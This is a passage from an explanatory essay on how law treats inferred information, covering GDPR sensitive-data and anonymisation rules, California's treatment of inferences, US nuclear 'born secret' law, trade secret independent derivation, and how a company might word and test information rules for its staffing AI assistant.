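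The governments then revised the exception. *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, from the news service Agence Europe, reports a version in which AI developers could not use the exception for data collected through users' prompts. On 21 October 2026, the Council announced its negotiating position in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to SCL, a British association for technology law, the position adds safeguards to the exceptions for AI and for biometric checks, and keeps the current definition of personal data. Neither SCL's summary nor *Digital Rulebook* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, mentions a return to "directly reveal". If the final law does not change the main prohibition, the reading in OT will stand.

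A separate clause on AI has attracted more protest. *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, in The Paypers, reports the objections of noyb, the privacy group of the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems. Noyb argues that the clause would presume companies have a legitimate interest in using personal data for AI, so they would not need consent. *A Tempting Shortcut*, on the European Law Blog, more cautiously describes a risk that the legislature would settle in advance part of what companies must now justify case by case. Under either reading, a company using special category data would also need one of the exceptions in Article 9, because a legitimate interest does not satisfy that article.

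The European Parliament has not yet agreed its position. Two of its committees had produced a draft report by the summer, according to *EU regulations* in the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore. *Data Privacy Ranking*, on the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS, counts more than 1,000 amendments from members. Lewis Silkin wrote on 10 November that talks between the two institutions would start only once Parliament had a position, and that EU leaders aim to finish all their simplification packages by the end of 2027.

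### Whether an inference is itself personal data

Article 9 of the GDPR covers data from which sensitive information can be inferred, as well as the inferred information itself. A person's right to see or correct an inference about them depends on whether the inference counts as their personal data.

The Court's first answer, in YS (2014), was restrictive. Applicants for Dutch residence permits had asked to see internal memos in which officials analysed their cases. The Court held that the facts about the applicants in those memos were personal data, but that the legal analysis was not. People have a right to see their data so that they can check that the data are accurate and lawfully processed. In the Court's view, extending this right to the analysis would have turned it into a right to see government documents.

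Three years later the Court took a broader view in Nowak. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed an exam and wanted to see his script. The Court held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. Opinions and assessments qualify, as facts do, if they relate to the person through their content, purpose or effect. The EDPB illustrates effect with a taxi company that tracks its cars to plan routes. The records are about cars, but they also show when a driver takes a break, and the company could treat the driver differently as a result.

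The Court has not overruled YS, but a note that reads "Dana is probably ill" looks much more like an examiner's comment than an explanation of immigration law. If the staffing assistant saves such a note, Dana can normally ask to see it, but getting it corrected is harder. If she is healthy and the note gives a 62% probability of illness, the company could answer that the note is accurate because 62% is not a certainty. Nowak could not have used the right to correction to improve his answers after the examination.

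In A Right to Reasonable Inferences (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who study technology law and ethics at Oxford, argued that European law protects inferences too weakly. Companies can learn the most from them, yet people have less power to see, correct or challenge them than they have over data they supplied themselves. The two proposed a new right for high-risk inferences, which are those that invade privacy or damage a reputation, are hard to verify, and feed into important decisions. Before using such an inference, a company would have to explain:

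- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision
- whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable

The person could then challenge an unreasonable inference. In Dana's case, better software would help the company only with the third point. The first two would still be difficult, because few people would accept choosing a project leader by guessing about illness from leave dates.

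The proposal is mainly a use rule. Unlike a rule about accuracy, its first two requirements allow someone to object to a correct inference. But they require a judge or regulator to decide which inferences society finds acceptable, and people disagree about that. A car insurer's inference from a customer's age may seem fair to one person and discriminatory to another.

Later judgments have provided part of what Wachter and Mittelstadt wanted. In SCHUFA (2023), the Court held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score that a lender relies on heavily. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (2025), it held that people subject to such decisions can demand an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data. These rights apply only after a decision has been made, and only if it was automated. They might not apply to the staffing assistant if a manager really made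 the final choice.

### California's treatment of inferences

The EU left its judges to decide whether inferences count as personal information, while the California Consumer Privacy Act includes them in its definition. They count under the Act if a business draws them from other personal information to create a profile of someone's preferences, behaviour, attitudes or similar traits.

Businesses had argued that they did not have to disclose their own inferences about consumers because consumers had not provided them. Attorney General Rob Bonta rejected this argument in a formal opinion in March 2022. He concluded that consumers' right to know what a business holds about them covers its internal inferences, even those drawn from public records that the law does not otherwise cover. The right only covers inferences used to build a profile of the consumer, so a shop that works out a customer's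 full postcode just to deliver a parcel does not have to disclose it.

A business may protect its algorithm as a trade secret, but it can't withhold an inference just by calling it a trade secret. If Dana worked in California for a company large enough for the Act to apply, she could ask for the assistant's conclusion about her health, but the company could keep secret how the assistant weighs leave dates. California's courts give the opinion weight but aren't bound by it. A company that must show Dana its inference also doesn't necessarily have to delete it, because the Act's right to deletion covers only information that a business collected from the consumer.

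For sensitive information, California uses the purpose test that the EU's Court rejected. Consumers may tell a business to limit its use of sensitive information, such as data revealing ethnic origin or religion. This right applies only if the business has the purpose of inferring characteristics about them. The florist can keep the delivery list without worrying about surnames, but a broker that sorts the same list by probable ethnicity can't claim the exemption. The test's weakness, as OT's case showed, is that a publisher with innocent purposes may supply the clues from which others draw the inference.

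### When data stop being personal

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so a company can avoid all of these rules if nobody can link its data to a person. The EDPB adopted draft guidelines on this subject for public consultation on 7 July 2026. Under the draft, the first question is whether information relates to a person, and the second is whether that person is identified or identifiable. Identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a way that allows them to be treated differently, and this does not require a name. On a street where many people wear black suits and many are walking dogs, "the person in a black suit who is also walking a dog" may pick out one individual.

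The chance of identification need not be zero, but it must be insignificant given the "means reasonably likely to be used". A method is not reasonably likely to be used if it is impossible, would take disproportionate time, money or labour, or is against the law. A legal ban doesn't count if there is good evidence that people ignore it. A contractual promise can support technical protections but not replace them. The abilities of others also count, so a method is still reasonably likely to be used if a business partner can't carry it out but could easily hire someone who can.

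The guidelines set out three criteria:

- No record isolation: the data contain no combination of characteristics that belongs to only one person.
- No linkage: nobody can match records in the data with other information about the same people.
- No inference: nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" inference from the data.

Data that meet all three criteria are anonymous. If they fail one, they may still be anonymous, but the company has to examine whether the failure lets someone identify a person.

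The third criterion needs the most explanation, because people can infer something about somebody from almost any useful data. An inference is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is also meaningful only if it could affect that person's rights or interests and comes from the data in question rather than from general knowledge or population patterns. Someone might infer from "green is a popular colour" that Connor likes green, but that does not make the original sentence Connor's personal data.

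One way to test whether an inference depends on a person's record is to produce the data again without that record and see whether the inference still works. In the EDPB's example, a company publishes that it pays its engineers €550,000 a year in total. Its internal reports show that it has six engineers, five of whom work in a team whose pay totals €480,000. The sixth therefore earns €70,000. Without the sixth engineer's record, both totals would be €480,000 and nobody could infer the salary, so the inference depends on that record. Anyone who can see both the published total and the internal reports therefore has personal data, while someone who can see only the published total does not.

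The test gives the opposite result for a bank that learns from old loans which customers tend to default and then turns down a new applicant. The applicant was never in the old data, so removing their record changes nothing, and the data can still be anonymous, but the bank's conclusion about the applicant is personal data. This resembles the smoking argument. The test's comparison between two versions of a dataset is also close to the one behind differential privacy, although the guidelines set no numerical limit.

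It has the same difficulty with relatives and housemates. The clinic's figures in the earlier example made it likely that Maria was infected even without her record, so by the comparison test, the inference does not depend on her data. Yet it comes from the five people she lives with, not from the population at large, which the guidelines describe as a large group known through a sample. The guidelines do not say which consideration should prevail in such a case.

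An inference also has to be reliable enough for someone to act on it. In another of the EDPB's examples, an attacker estimates the salaries of everyone in a large organisation, gets only one right, and can't tell which. This does not violate the criterion. The census reconstruction is more serious by this standard, because the published tables themselves showed which blocks had only one possible solution. But if a method reliably identifies even one person in a large dataset, the dataset fails the criterion, and the company must treat all of it as personal data unless it can handle the identifiable part separately.

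### The same data in different hands

A dataset can be personal data for one holder and anonymous for another, because only one of them may be able to identify the people in it. The Court confirmed this in EDPS v SRB in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had taken over a Spanish bank, Banco Popular, and asked its former shareholders and creditors for comments. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The SRB had a list matching the codes to names, but Deloitte had no access to it.

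This technique is called pseudonymisation. The EU's data protection supervisor argued that the comments remained personal data in Deloitte's hands because the list still existed. The Court held that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data for everyone who holds them. It depends on whether the holder has means reasonably likely to identify the people. The SRB still had to tell the people who wrote the comments that Deloitte might receive them, because the comments were personal data when the SRB collected them.

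The guidelines turn this judgment into practical rules. The table applies these rules to a hospital that removes the names from patient records but keeps a list linking each record to its patient.

| Who holds the records | Status of the records |
|---|---|
| The hospital | Personal data |
| A software company working on the hospital's instructions | Personal data, even if the company cannot identify anyone |
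| An independent institute that has no realistic way to identify patients | Anonymous |
| An independent institute that could easily hire someone to identify them | Personal data |

The rule in the second row prevents the hospital from escaping the GDPR by outsourcing its work. Under the same rule, a company that runs an AI assistant on an employer's behalf can't call the employer's files anonymous merely because it doesn't recognise the names. In the third row, the records become personal data for the institute too if it is reasonably likely to pass them to someone who could identify the patients.

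The Digital Omnibus would put something like this into law. The Commission wanted the definition of personal data to reflect the SRB judgment, as the IAPP explains in *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. The governments' first compromise, dated 20 February 2026, removed the change. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the removal in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council's October position keeps the existing definition but adds an Article 25a on when pseudonymised data are personal. Lewis Silkin reads this as reflecting the SRB judgment and the EDPB's draft.

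According to The Paypers, noyb thinks it narrows the definition, so that user numbers, tracking codes and internet addresses would regularly fall outside the GDPR. The EDPB's draft reaches the opposite conclusion for advertising. It describes a company that receives only codes derived from people's devices and uses them to follow the same people across websites and choose their advertisements. The company never learns their names, but the codes are personal data in its hands because it distinguishes people and treats them differently. If regulators and courts interpret Article 25a in the same way, the GDPR will still cover most online tracking. Companies would still make the first assessment themselves, and outsiders may find it hard to check what a company can do with its data.

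### What changes as inference gets cheaper

These definitions depend on what readers can work out, so a file's legal status can change without anyone editing the file. The EDPB expects developments in AI, especially agents, to reduce the time and money needed to identify people, including by gathering scattered public information. In the experiments described earlier, an agent already identified many forum users for a few dollars per attempt.

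Suppose a skilled investigator needs ten hours at €40 an hour to search for one person in a dataset of 10,000. Searching for everyone would cost €4 million. An agent that costs €3 per person could do it for €30,000. If half the searches succeed and a data broker earns €10 from each success, the results are worth €50,000. The broker would lose €3.95 million by hiring investigators but make €20,000 by using the agent. The EDPB wants companies to take such gains into account to the extent that they offset the cost, though it warns against assuming that nobody will try because nobody has a motive.

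When the chance of identification is no longer insignificant, the data become personal again, and whoever controls them is accountable for any further processing. The EDPB recommends safety margins and regular reassessment. A hospital that keeps its records in a locked system can do this. But thousands of copies of a newspaper archive or an open research dataset may already exist, and the publisher can't recall them after a new assessment.

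Easier inference also brings more data under Article 9. If a better model can infer illness from calendars, more calendars contain health data under the reading in OT, and their holders need explicit consent or another exception to process them. The two effects reinforce each other. A file of anonymous shopping records might first become linkable to named people and then reveal which of them are pregnant. The Court has not decided whether data count as sensitive whenever the best available software could make the inference, or only when the holder could plausibly make it. Under the first test, more of the florist's records would become sensitive as software improved, even if the florist never bought any.

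The anonymous staff survey at Dana's company would face both problems. The reply about the Lisbon trip contains no name, so an independent research firm without the company's calendars might be able to treat it as anonymous. But the company has the calendars and expense claims, and once its assistant can match them to the reply in seconds, the reply is almost certainly personal data in the company's hands. If it also hints at her treatment, it may be health data.

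An instruction to the assistant not to identify anyone would be harder to enforce than a contract, and the EDPB gives even a binding contract only a supporting role. To keep the replies anonymous, the company would do better to leave them with the research firm and receive only totals for groups large enough that individual replies can't be worked out by subtraction.

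## Nuclear secrecy and trade secrets: opposite rules on independent derivation

American trade secret law and nuclear secrecy law take opposite approaches to independent derivation, which means reaching a secret by one's own work from lawful sources, without access to the secret itself. Suppose a glue maker keeps it secret that its best product has to set at exactly 142 °C, and a rival's chemist finds the same temperature by running 200 trials, without ever seeing the company's files. Under trade secret law, the rival may use the figure and even publish it. If the figure concerned the design of a nuclear weapon, the US government holds that the same chemist could commit a crime by publishing it.

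### Secret from the moment someone works it out

That position rests on the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954. The Act created a category called Restricted Data. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* entry, this category covers all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material (plutonium and enriched uranium); and the use of that material to produce energy. The definition leaves out only what the government has declassified or moved to another category. It doesn't mention who produced the information or what sources they used.

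Most U.S. government information becomes secret only when an official decides to classify it. Arvin Quist explains in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* that Restricted Data needs no such decision. It is classified as soon as it exists, which is why people call it "born classified" or "born secret". It doesn't have to belong to the government. Quist points out that a private citizen could produce Restricted Data and then lack the security clearance needed to keep it.

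Congress considered a narrower category in the first draft of the 1946 Act, which would have restricted technical information but left basic science free. According to Quist, the drafters found it hard to draw a line between the two, and the final version covered nearly everything about atomic energy.

Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, someone who passes on Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for life. Someone who has "reason to believe" that the data will be used in that way faces up to ten years. Both offences apply to people who hold the data "lawfully or unlawfully", so having obtained it honestly is no defence. Acquiring Restricted Data is a crime only if the person intends to injure the country or help another one.

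The Act mostly works as a use rule, although "born secret" sounds like a knowledge rule. Quist notes that it forbids communicating Restricted Data to unauthorised people but not generating it, so the chemist may work out the forbidden figure as long as she doesn't tell her colleagues.

### The magazine article about the hydrogen bomb

The government has gone to court only once to enforce this rule against a private party who refused to comply. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish "The H-Bomb Secret" by Howard Morland, a freelance writer. According to *AI "Born Secret"?*, an analysis of the Act by Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson of Princeton, Morland interviewed scientists and Department of Energy employees and combined what he learned with other public information. Officials offered to rewrite the article without the Restricted Data. In his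 reply, quoted in vLex's *The H-Bomb Case*, the magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, said he was "incredulous" that a writer with so little background could have uncovered such an important secret.

When the magazine rejected the offer, the government sued. It accepted that some of the information was already public, but argued that the danger came from concepts that nobody had published together before. This is the mosaic effect, which also let Tom infer the closure of the Leeds office from three ordinary documents.

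Robert Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, granted the government a preliminary injunction against publishing the technical passages. He relied partly on a statement by the physicist Hans Bethe that the article described essential features of such weapons that were missing from the public literature. Warren also thought that Morland's skill mattered, since a writer has to recognise which facts are relevant, ask the right questions and make good guesses. His example was the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

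Taylor's calculation shows that skilled readers can infer more from the same material than others can, as the reader who knew about chemotherapy cycles did from Dana's leave dates. To protect the figure by restricting data, a government would have had to withhold the photograph. The rule reaches further because it restricts the calculation itself, which limits what a physicist may say about a public photograph.

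Warren did not think the article would let anyone build a weapon at home. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement", he wrote, because the work needs a large industry and many skilled people. But he feared the article might save a medium-sized country time by steering it away from dead ends. Only five countries then had a hydrogen bomb, 26 years after the first American one. He also reasoned that a later court could lift a mistaken ban on the article, whereas a nuclear war would be irreversible.

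The case never produced a final ruling. While it was on appeal, a Wisconsin newspaper, the *Press Connection*, published a letter containing much the same information, and the government dropped the case. The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records the dismissal on 1 October. The magazine published the article in November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. A preliminary injunction means only that a judge thinks the government is likely to win. No higher court has decided whether the Constitution allows the government to silence someone who works out a nuclear secret from open sources.

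### When the secret is someone's own invention

Morland worked out something the government already knew, but the Act can also cover an invention the government has never seen. In the 1990s the Australian company Silex Systems developed SILEX, a way of enriching uranium with lasers. Quist reports that on 26 June 2001 the US Secretary of Energy declared certain privately generated information about the process to be Restricted Data.

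A 1998 regulation had added a safeguard by requiring the Secretary or Deputy Secretary to decide personally and in writing whether to classify private work. This requirement fits badly with the idea that the information is secret from birth. If it is, the Secretary is only recognising a status it already has, and the inventor may have broken the law by discussing it beforehand. If the written decision makes it secret, private work is not born secret. The first interpretation follows the Act more closely, but the second is fairer to inventors.

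SILEX was the first case under the 1998 regulation, but the government had restricted private work before. Secrecy News, a publication of the Federation of American Scientists, at first called the case unique and then issued a correction. A former head of classification at the Department of Energy recalled that in the early 1970s the government had treated as classified some laser fusion technology belonging to KMS Fusion, a private company. In 1972, officials published a notice telling anyone who had demonstrated a new way of separating isotopes to report it, so that the government could tell the inventor what was secret.

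Most people who received such a request complied. Quist describes four companies that were doing their own research on gas centrifuges, another method of enriching uranium, in the 1960s. They stopped when officials asked them to. In 1950 *Scientific American* removed several sentences from an article by Bethe on the hydrogen bomb and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. The number of court cases is therefore a poor measure of how much work the rule has affected.

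### How far outsiders can get

The Nth Country Experiment tested whether outsiders could design a nuclear weapon from open literature alone. From 1964 to 1967, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, employed a few recent physics PhDs with no weapons experience to attempt it. The laboratory judged their design credible, although its published report is heavily censored.

The experiment was a paper exercise, so it is weak evidence of whether the same people could have obtained the materials or built anything. The laboratory also helped by telling them how their proposed tests would have turned out. The experiment does show that withholding documents would not have stopped well-trained people from getting far. Zhang and Henderson give the later example of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a bomb on paper from public information in 1976. They say the government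 then classified his work.

Other episodes suggest that secrecy can still cause delay, because independent work often goes wrong. In 1940, before any law required it, American physicists withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made errors in similar measurements and so rejected graphite. Quist thinks the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result. Warren gave a similar example from the late 1930s, when French physicists left an essential step out of their chain-reaction calculation and no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.

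These examples suggest that secrecy cannot stop a determined expert from working out a fact, but it can keep other people from correcting their mistakes by reading the right answer. The physicists of 1940 also achieved this by agreeing among themselves not to publish, which shows that secrecy can be useful but not that the born-secret rule is necessary.

### The dispute over the rule

The main constitutional objection is that an injunction against publication is a prior restraint, which stops speech before a full trial has shown it to be illegal. American courts presume that such orders are invalid. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War, and two justices would have required proof of direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Warren thought that the hydrogen bomb article met this standard. But the harm was neither very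 direct nor immediate, because the article might have given some unnamed country a faster route to a weapon only years later, and only if that country also had the necessary industry.

Another objection is that people cannot tell in advance what they may say. The Act names broad subjects, and the details that still matter within them are secret. Morland couldn't look up whether his guesses were both correct and still restricted. Warren rejected the complaint that the law was too vague, but Zhang and Henderson observe that once he had found that the article could be harmful, he seemed to assume that the publisher had "reason to believe" it could be. On that reading, the "reason to believe" requirement gives an honest author little protection.

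Enforcement can also confirm the secret. Morland was an amateur whose article might have been wrong, but after Bethe's statement in the lawsuit, any reader of the court's opinion knew that large parts of the article were right. A database that withholds Bob's diagnosis only when he has cancer has the same problem. To avoid it, the government would have to object equally to correct and incorrect articles, which would restrict far more speech.

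Officials also struggle to keep track of what they have released. During the case, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a sensitive weapons report, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. The government replied that earlier disclosures should not decide the matter and that a court should consider how much the new article would add to them.

The government's best argument is that the harm does not depend on how the author obtained the information. A foreign weapons programme gains as much from the article if its author deduced the contents as if a spy had stolen them. A rule that exempted independent derivation would also be easy to evade, because someone with a leaked document could find public sources for each claim afterwards and present the result as original research.

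The Act is also less severe than its definition of Restricted Data suggests. Officials must keep reviewing Restricted Data and release whatever they can without "undue risk", and under the 1998 regulation, they must release information if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy. The government's argument is therefore fairly persuasive when it has reviewed a specific article and warned the author, but much weaker when a physicist publishes a result without knowing that anyone considers it secret.

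### What the rule would mean for AI models

Zhang and Henderson ask how the Act would apply to a language model that can work out how to build a nuclear weapon. They conclude that a model's answer may communicate Restricted Data even if the model assembled it entirely from public sources, as Morland did. Under the Act, the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could demand information from the developer to examine such answers.

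Zhang and Henderson distinguish between running a model on a company's own computers and publishing its weights, the numbers that make up the model. A company that runs the model itself can filter the answers, so perhaps only the answers are Restricted Data. If it publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without a filter. The weights themselves might then be born secret, and the company could not recall them. It is easier to accept that weights are secret if the model has memorised a secret text than if it knows only ordinary physics and has to reason its way to the answer, because in the second case no particular weights contain the secret. The model that identified Paris from scattered distances, for example, had never read a sentence naming the city. They leave open when such a synthesis becomes classified, and they want the government to test AI systems that can do research on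 their own.

Their estimate of a "high chance" of liability for such answers may be too confident. Their main precedent is a preliminary ruling by one district judge, which does not bind other courts. *The Progressive* had chosen the text it wanted to print, and officials had told it which parts they considered secret. A chatbot's developer doesn't know in advance what the model will write to each user, so it would be harder to show that the developer had reason to expect harm from a particular disclosure.

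Developers' own warnings could fill some of that gap. Zhang and Henderson quote Anthropic's October 2024 statement that models were getting substantially closer to posing real risks in fields that include nuclear weapons. A prosecutor could cite this as evidence that the company knew what might happen. That would give companies a reason not to investigate or discuss these risks, when a safety rule should encourage them to do both.

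A developer also can't check its model's answers against secrets it isn't allowed to see, so one solution is for officials to do the testing. In the *Memorandum on Advancing the United States* of October 2024, President Biden ordered the Department of Energy to develop rapid tests of nuclear risks from AI models, including tests that use Restricted Data. The following month, Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) described one such collaboration. Zhang and Henderson worry that such informal contacts suit a few large companies, and want a clear procedure that smaller developers can use too.

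They also note that the federal Act might override state laws on the same risks, such as parts of California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the legislature passed in 2024 but the governor vetoed. They doubt that restricting information is the right approach at all. If ordinary people can use models that reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments may achieve more by controlling later steps. Controls on materials, for instance, work equally well however someone learned the design.

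### Why trade secret law protects the rival chemist

Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. In Kewanee Oil v. Bicron (1974), a company had spent more than $1 million learning to grow large crystals for radiation detectors. Some of its employees, who had signed agreements to keep the process confidential, left for a new competitor, Bicron, which grew a crystal of the same size within about nine months. The US Supreme Court held that federal patent law did not prevent Ohio from protecting the process as a trade secret.

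The Court also explained that this protection does not stop anyone from discovering the secret by fair and honest means, such as independent invention or reverse engineering (working backwards from a finished product to find out how it was made). The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 sets the same limit. It forbids acquiring a secret by "improper means", such as theft, bribery, deception or breach of a duty of secrecy, but does not count reverse engineering or independent derivation as improper.

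The glue maker's rival may therefore run its own trials or buy a tube of glue and analyse it. It may not bribe an employee for the number, although all three methods produce the same 142 °C. A patent can stop even independent inventors, but its owner has to publish the invention and the protection usually lasts 20 years. Trade secret law allows independent invention because otherwise a company could have a monopoly without publishing anything, and few would bother with patents.

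This makes trade secret law close to a dependence rule. We can test the rival's figure as we tested the staffing assistant, by imagining that the secret file was blank. The chemist's trials would still give 142 °C, but the bribed employee would have nothing to sell.

### Proving independence with a clean room

A company that works out a rival's trade secret independently may still have to convince a court that it did. The secret's owner has to prove that the company used improper means, but these are usually hidden, so courts accept indirect evidence. If the company once had access to the secret and then produced something very similar, a judge may infer that it copied.

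Companies can prepare for this with a clean-room procedure, which separates the people who have seen a competitor's work from those who create the new product. In the 1980s Phoenix Technologies used one to write a compatible version of the start-up software in IBM's personal computer. In outline, the procedure works as follows:

1. One team studies the original and describes what it does, but not how its code does it.
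2. A lawyer checks the description and removes anything that the new product must not copy.
3. A second team, whose members have never seen the original code, writes new code from the description.
4. The company records everything that passes between the two teams.

Phoenix was mainly worried about copyright, because IBM had printed its code in a manual that anyone could buy. The same procedure can provide evidence in a trade secret case, but only if the first team obtained its material lawfully. If a thief writes the chemist a note to "try 142 °C", it doesn't help that she never saw the stolen file.

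The procedure depends on knowing what the second team has seen. That is reasonably easy to establish for a programmer, but very hard for a language model trained on much of the internet. A log of the files the model opened during a project would not show whether its training data included a leaked copy of the secret. Its developer might be able to search the training data for exact copies, but could easily miss a paraphrase.

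### People who already know the secret

An employee who changes jobs still knows her old employer's secrets. Under the inevitable disclosure doctrine, some courts have stopped people from taking new jobs in which they would be bound to use such secrets. In PepsiCo v. Redmond (1995), a manager who knew PepsiCo's plans for its sports and fruit drinks left to work for Quaker, which sold Gatorade and Snapple. A federal appeals court upheld an order that kept him out of his new job for about five months. The judges thought he could hardly make decisions about Quaker's drinks without drawing on PepsiCo's plans.

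The inevitable disclosure doctrine comes closer to a knowledge rule than anything else in trade secret law, since it restricts people for what they know before they have misused it. Its supporters argue that waiting for misuse is pointless, because an owner can rarely detect which memory influenced a decision. But an employee who intends to keep every promise can still lose months of work, and California's courts reject the doctrine partly for this reason. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a court may not stop someone from taking a job, and any conditions it sets must rest on evidence of threatened misuse, not merely on what the person knows.

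People who learn a secret by accident can also face restrictions. In *Kewanee*, the Supreme Court listed accidental disclosure among the fair ways to discover a secret, but the laws that most states adopted later are stricter. Crowell & Moring's *Eleventh Circuit Solidifies Protection of Trade Secrets* (2020) discusses Florida's version, under which someone who learned a secret "by accident or mistake" can be liable for using it. If the glue maker sends its formula to the wrong address, a recipient who realises what it is may not be allowed to use it.

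### Public quotes, taken by the million

The line between reasoning from public information and taking a secret is hardest to draw when a machine collects the information. Compulife sells insurance agents access to a database of life insurance prices. The Eleventh Circuit (2024) says that Compulife encrypts the database and often receives prices before insurers publish them. But anyone can get free quotes from it online by entering details such as age, sex and whether they smoke.

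A group of competitors used a bot to request quotes in bulk. Mondaq's *Man vs Machine* puts the number at over 43 million in four days, or more than 120 a second. The exact number remained in dispute, and FisherBroyles (2024) reports that the trial court found it was between 3 million and 43.5 million. A person who looked up one quote a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need 25 years to collect 3 million quotes and about 360 years to collect 43 million.

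In *Compulife Software Inc. v. Moses Newman* (2020), the Eleventh Circuit rejected the trial judge's reasoning that taking public quotes could not be misappropriation, and sent the case back. The whole collection could still be secret even though each quote was public. Winston & Strawn's *Eleventh Circuit Rules That Scraping Publicly Available Data May Constitute Trade Secret* (2020) explains that, in the court's view, Compulife had implicitly allowed the public to look up as many quotes as is "humanly possible", but a bot can collect far more.

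The court compared the bot to a plane in an older case, du Pont v. Christopher (1970), in which photographers flew over a chemical plant that had no roof yet. The plant's layout would have revealed a secret process. Flying there was legal, but the judges held that du Pont should not have had to cover the whole site to protect itself. In August 2024 the Eleventh Circuit upheld a ruling against Compulife's competitors. According to Proskauer's *Court Rules That Scraping of Public Data by Competitor Constitutes Trade Secret* (2024), the ruling depended on how much of the database they had taken, which was enough to threaten Compulife's business.

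As in the Progressive case, the court protected a body of information even though its individual parts were public. But the competitors lost because of how they collected the quotes, whereas Morland's methods were irrelevant to whether his article contained Restricted Data. An actuary who worked out the same prices from insurers' publications would have done nothing wrong.

Critics object that the decision undermines the right to use public information. *A Closer Look at a Troubling Anti-Scraping Ruling from Spring* (2020), on Eric Goldman's blog, contrasts it with hiQ v. LinkedIn, in which another appeals court held that collecting publicly available data was not unauthorised access under a federal anti-hacking law. The cases involved different laws, so both decisions can be right, but a company that collects public data now has to consider both laws.

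A standard based on what is humanly possible is also vague and likely to become less useful. The court did not say how many quotes are too many. A person with an AI agent might request 50 quotes for a customer, which they could also do by hand. If 100,000 people did this and their agents shared the results, they would have 5 million quotes, although no one had taken an unusual number.

### What each law has to prove and what it costs

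In a nuclear case, the government has to show what the information is and what harm the speaker had reason to expect, while the owner of a trade secret has to show how the other party got the information or why that party had a duty not to use it.

| | Restricted Data, on the government's reading | Trade secrets |
|---|---|---|
| What makes information secret | Its subject | Its commercial value and the owner's efforts to protect it |
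| What someone may do with a secret they derived independently | Keep working on it, but not tell others if they have reason to expect harm | Use it and publish it |
| What the accuser must prove about the route | Nothing | Improper means, breach of a duty or, in some cases, an accident the recipient knew about |
| What happens if someone lawfully publishes it elsewhere | Formally, it stays restricted until the government declassifies it | It stops being a secret |

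The nuclear rule is simple to apply to a specific text, because the government can compare the text with what it knows and ignore the author's methods. Nearly all of the burden falls on people who reason honestly. They cannot protect themselves by keeping records of their work, and they may not know that they have reached a secret until an official tells them. If this is tolerable, it is because few people work on these subjects and the possible harm is enormous.

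Neither condition holds for most company secrets. If the plan to close the Leeds office had the same status as Restricted Data, Tom could break the rule by telling his team what he had worked out from the lease, the hiring freeze and the rail tickets. Anyone in Leeds who guessed the plan aloud could break it too. If trade secret rules applied instead, Tom's conclusion would be independent of the board paper. He might still owe his employer a duty to keep it to himself, but the company would have to prove that duty.

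Trade secret law leaves people who work out a secret honestly much freer, but their freedom depends on evidence of how they did it. The rival's chemist is safest if she has dated notes of all 200 trials and has never worked for the glue maker. A chemist who guessed the temperature correctly on her first attempt has done nothing wrong either, but she would find that much harder to prove.

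## How the rule could be worded for an AI agent

A court judging the rival's chemist has to rely on notes and witnesses to work out what she knew. A company can learn more about its own AI agent, because it writes the agent's instructions, can log every file the agent opens, and can rerun the task with different files. Dana's company can therefore choose any of the four kinds of rule and test whether its staffing assistant follows it.

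### Four instructions and how to test them

An access rule could read, "Do not open, search or query the medical folder or anything made from it, such as a summary, backup or search index." Under this rule, the assistant may still draw any conclusion from calendars, leave dates and expense claims. The company can check compliance from a log of requests, provided it has not overlooked a copy, such as the embedding of Dana's letter.

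The company could write a dependence rule: "Your plans must be the same whatever the medical folder contains." This also forbids indirect influence, for example through a hint that another program left in a shared file after reading Dana's letter. The company can test it by blanking her file and running the assistant again, but one rerun proves little because the assistant's answers vary from run to run. If the assistant picks Dana in about 60% of runs, a gap of up to about 14 percentage points could easily be chance with 100 runs on each version of the file. With 10,000 runs on each, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 1.4 points. The assistant that told Tom about the Leeds closure would still pass.

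"Do not become more than 50% confident that any employee is ill" is a knowledge rule. It permits the 17% estimate from Dana's leave dates alone and forbids the 62% estimate from both clues, even if the assistant never acts on it. Logs do not record such beliefs, and asking the assistant how likely Dana is to be ill might prompt an inference it had not yet made. Its answer also might not match whatever influences its plans. Estimating the assistant's beliefs from outside would be even less reliable than estimating Mallory's was, because a language model can draw on far more information than she could.

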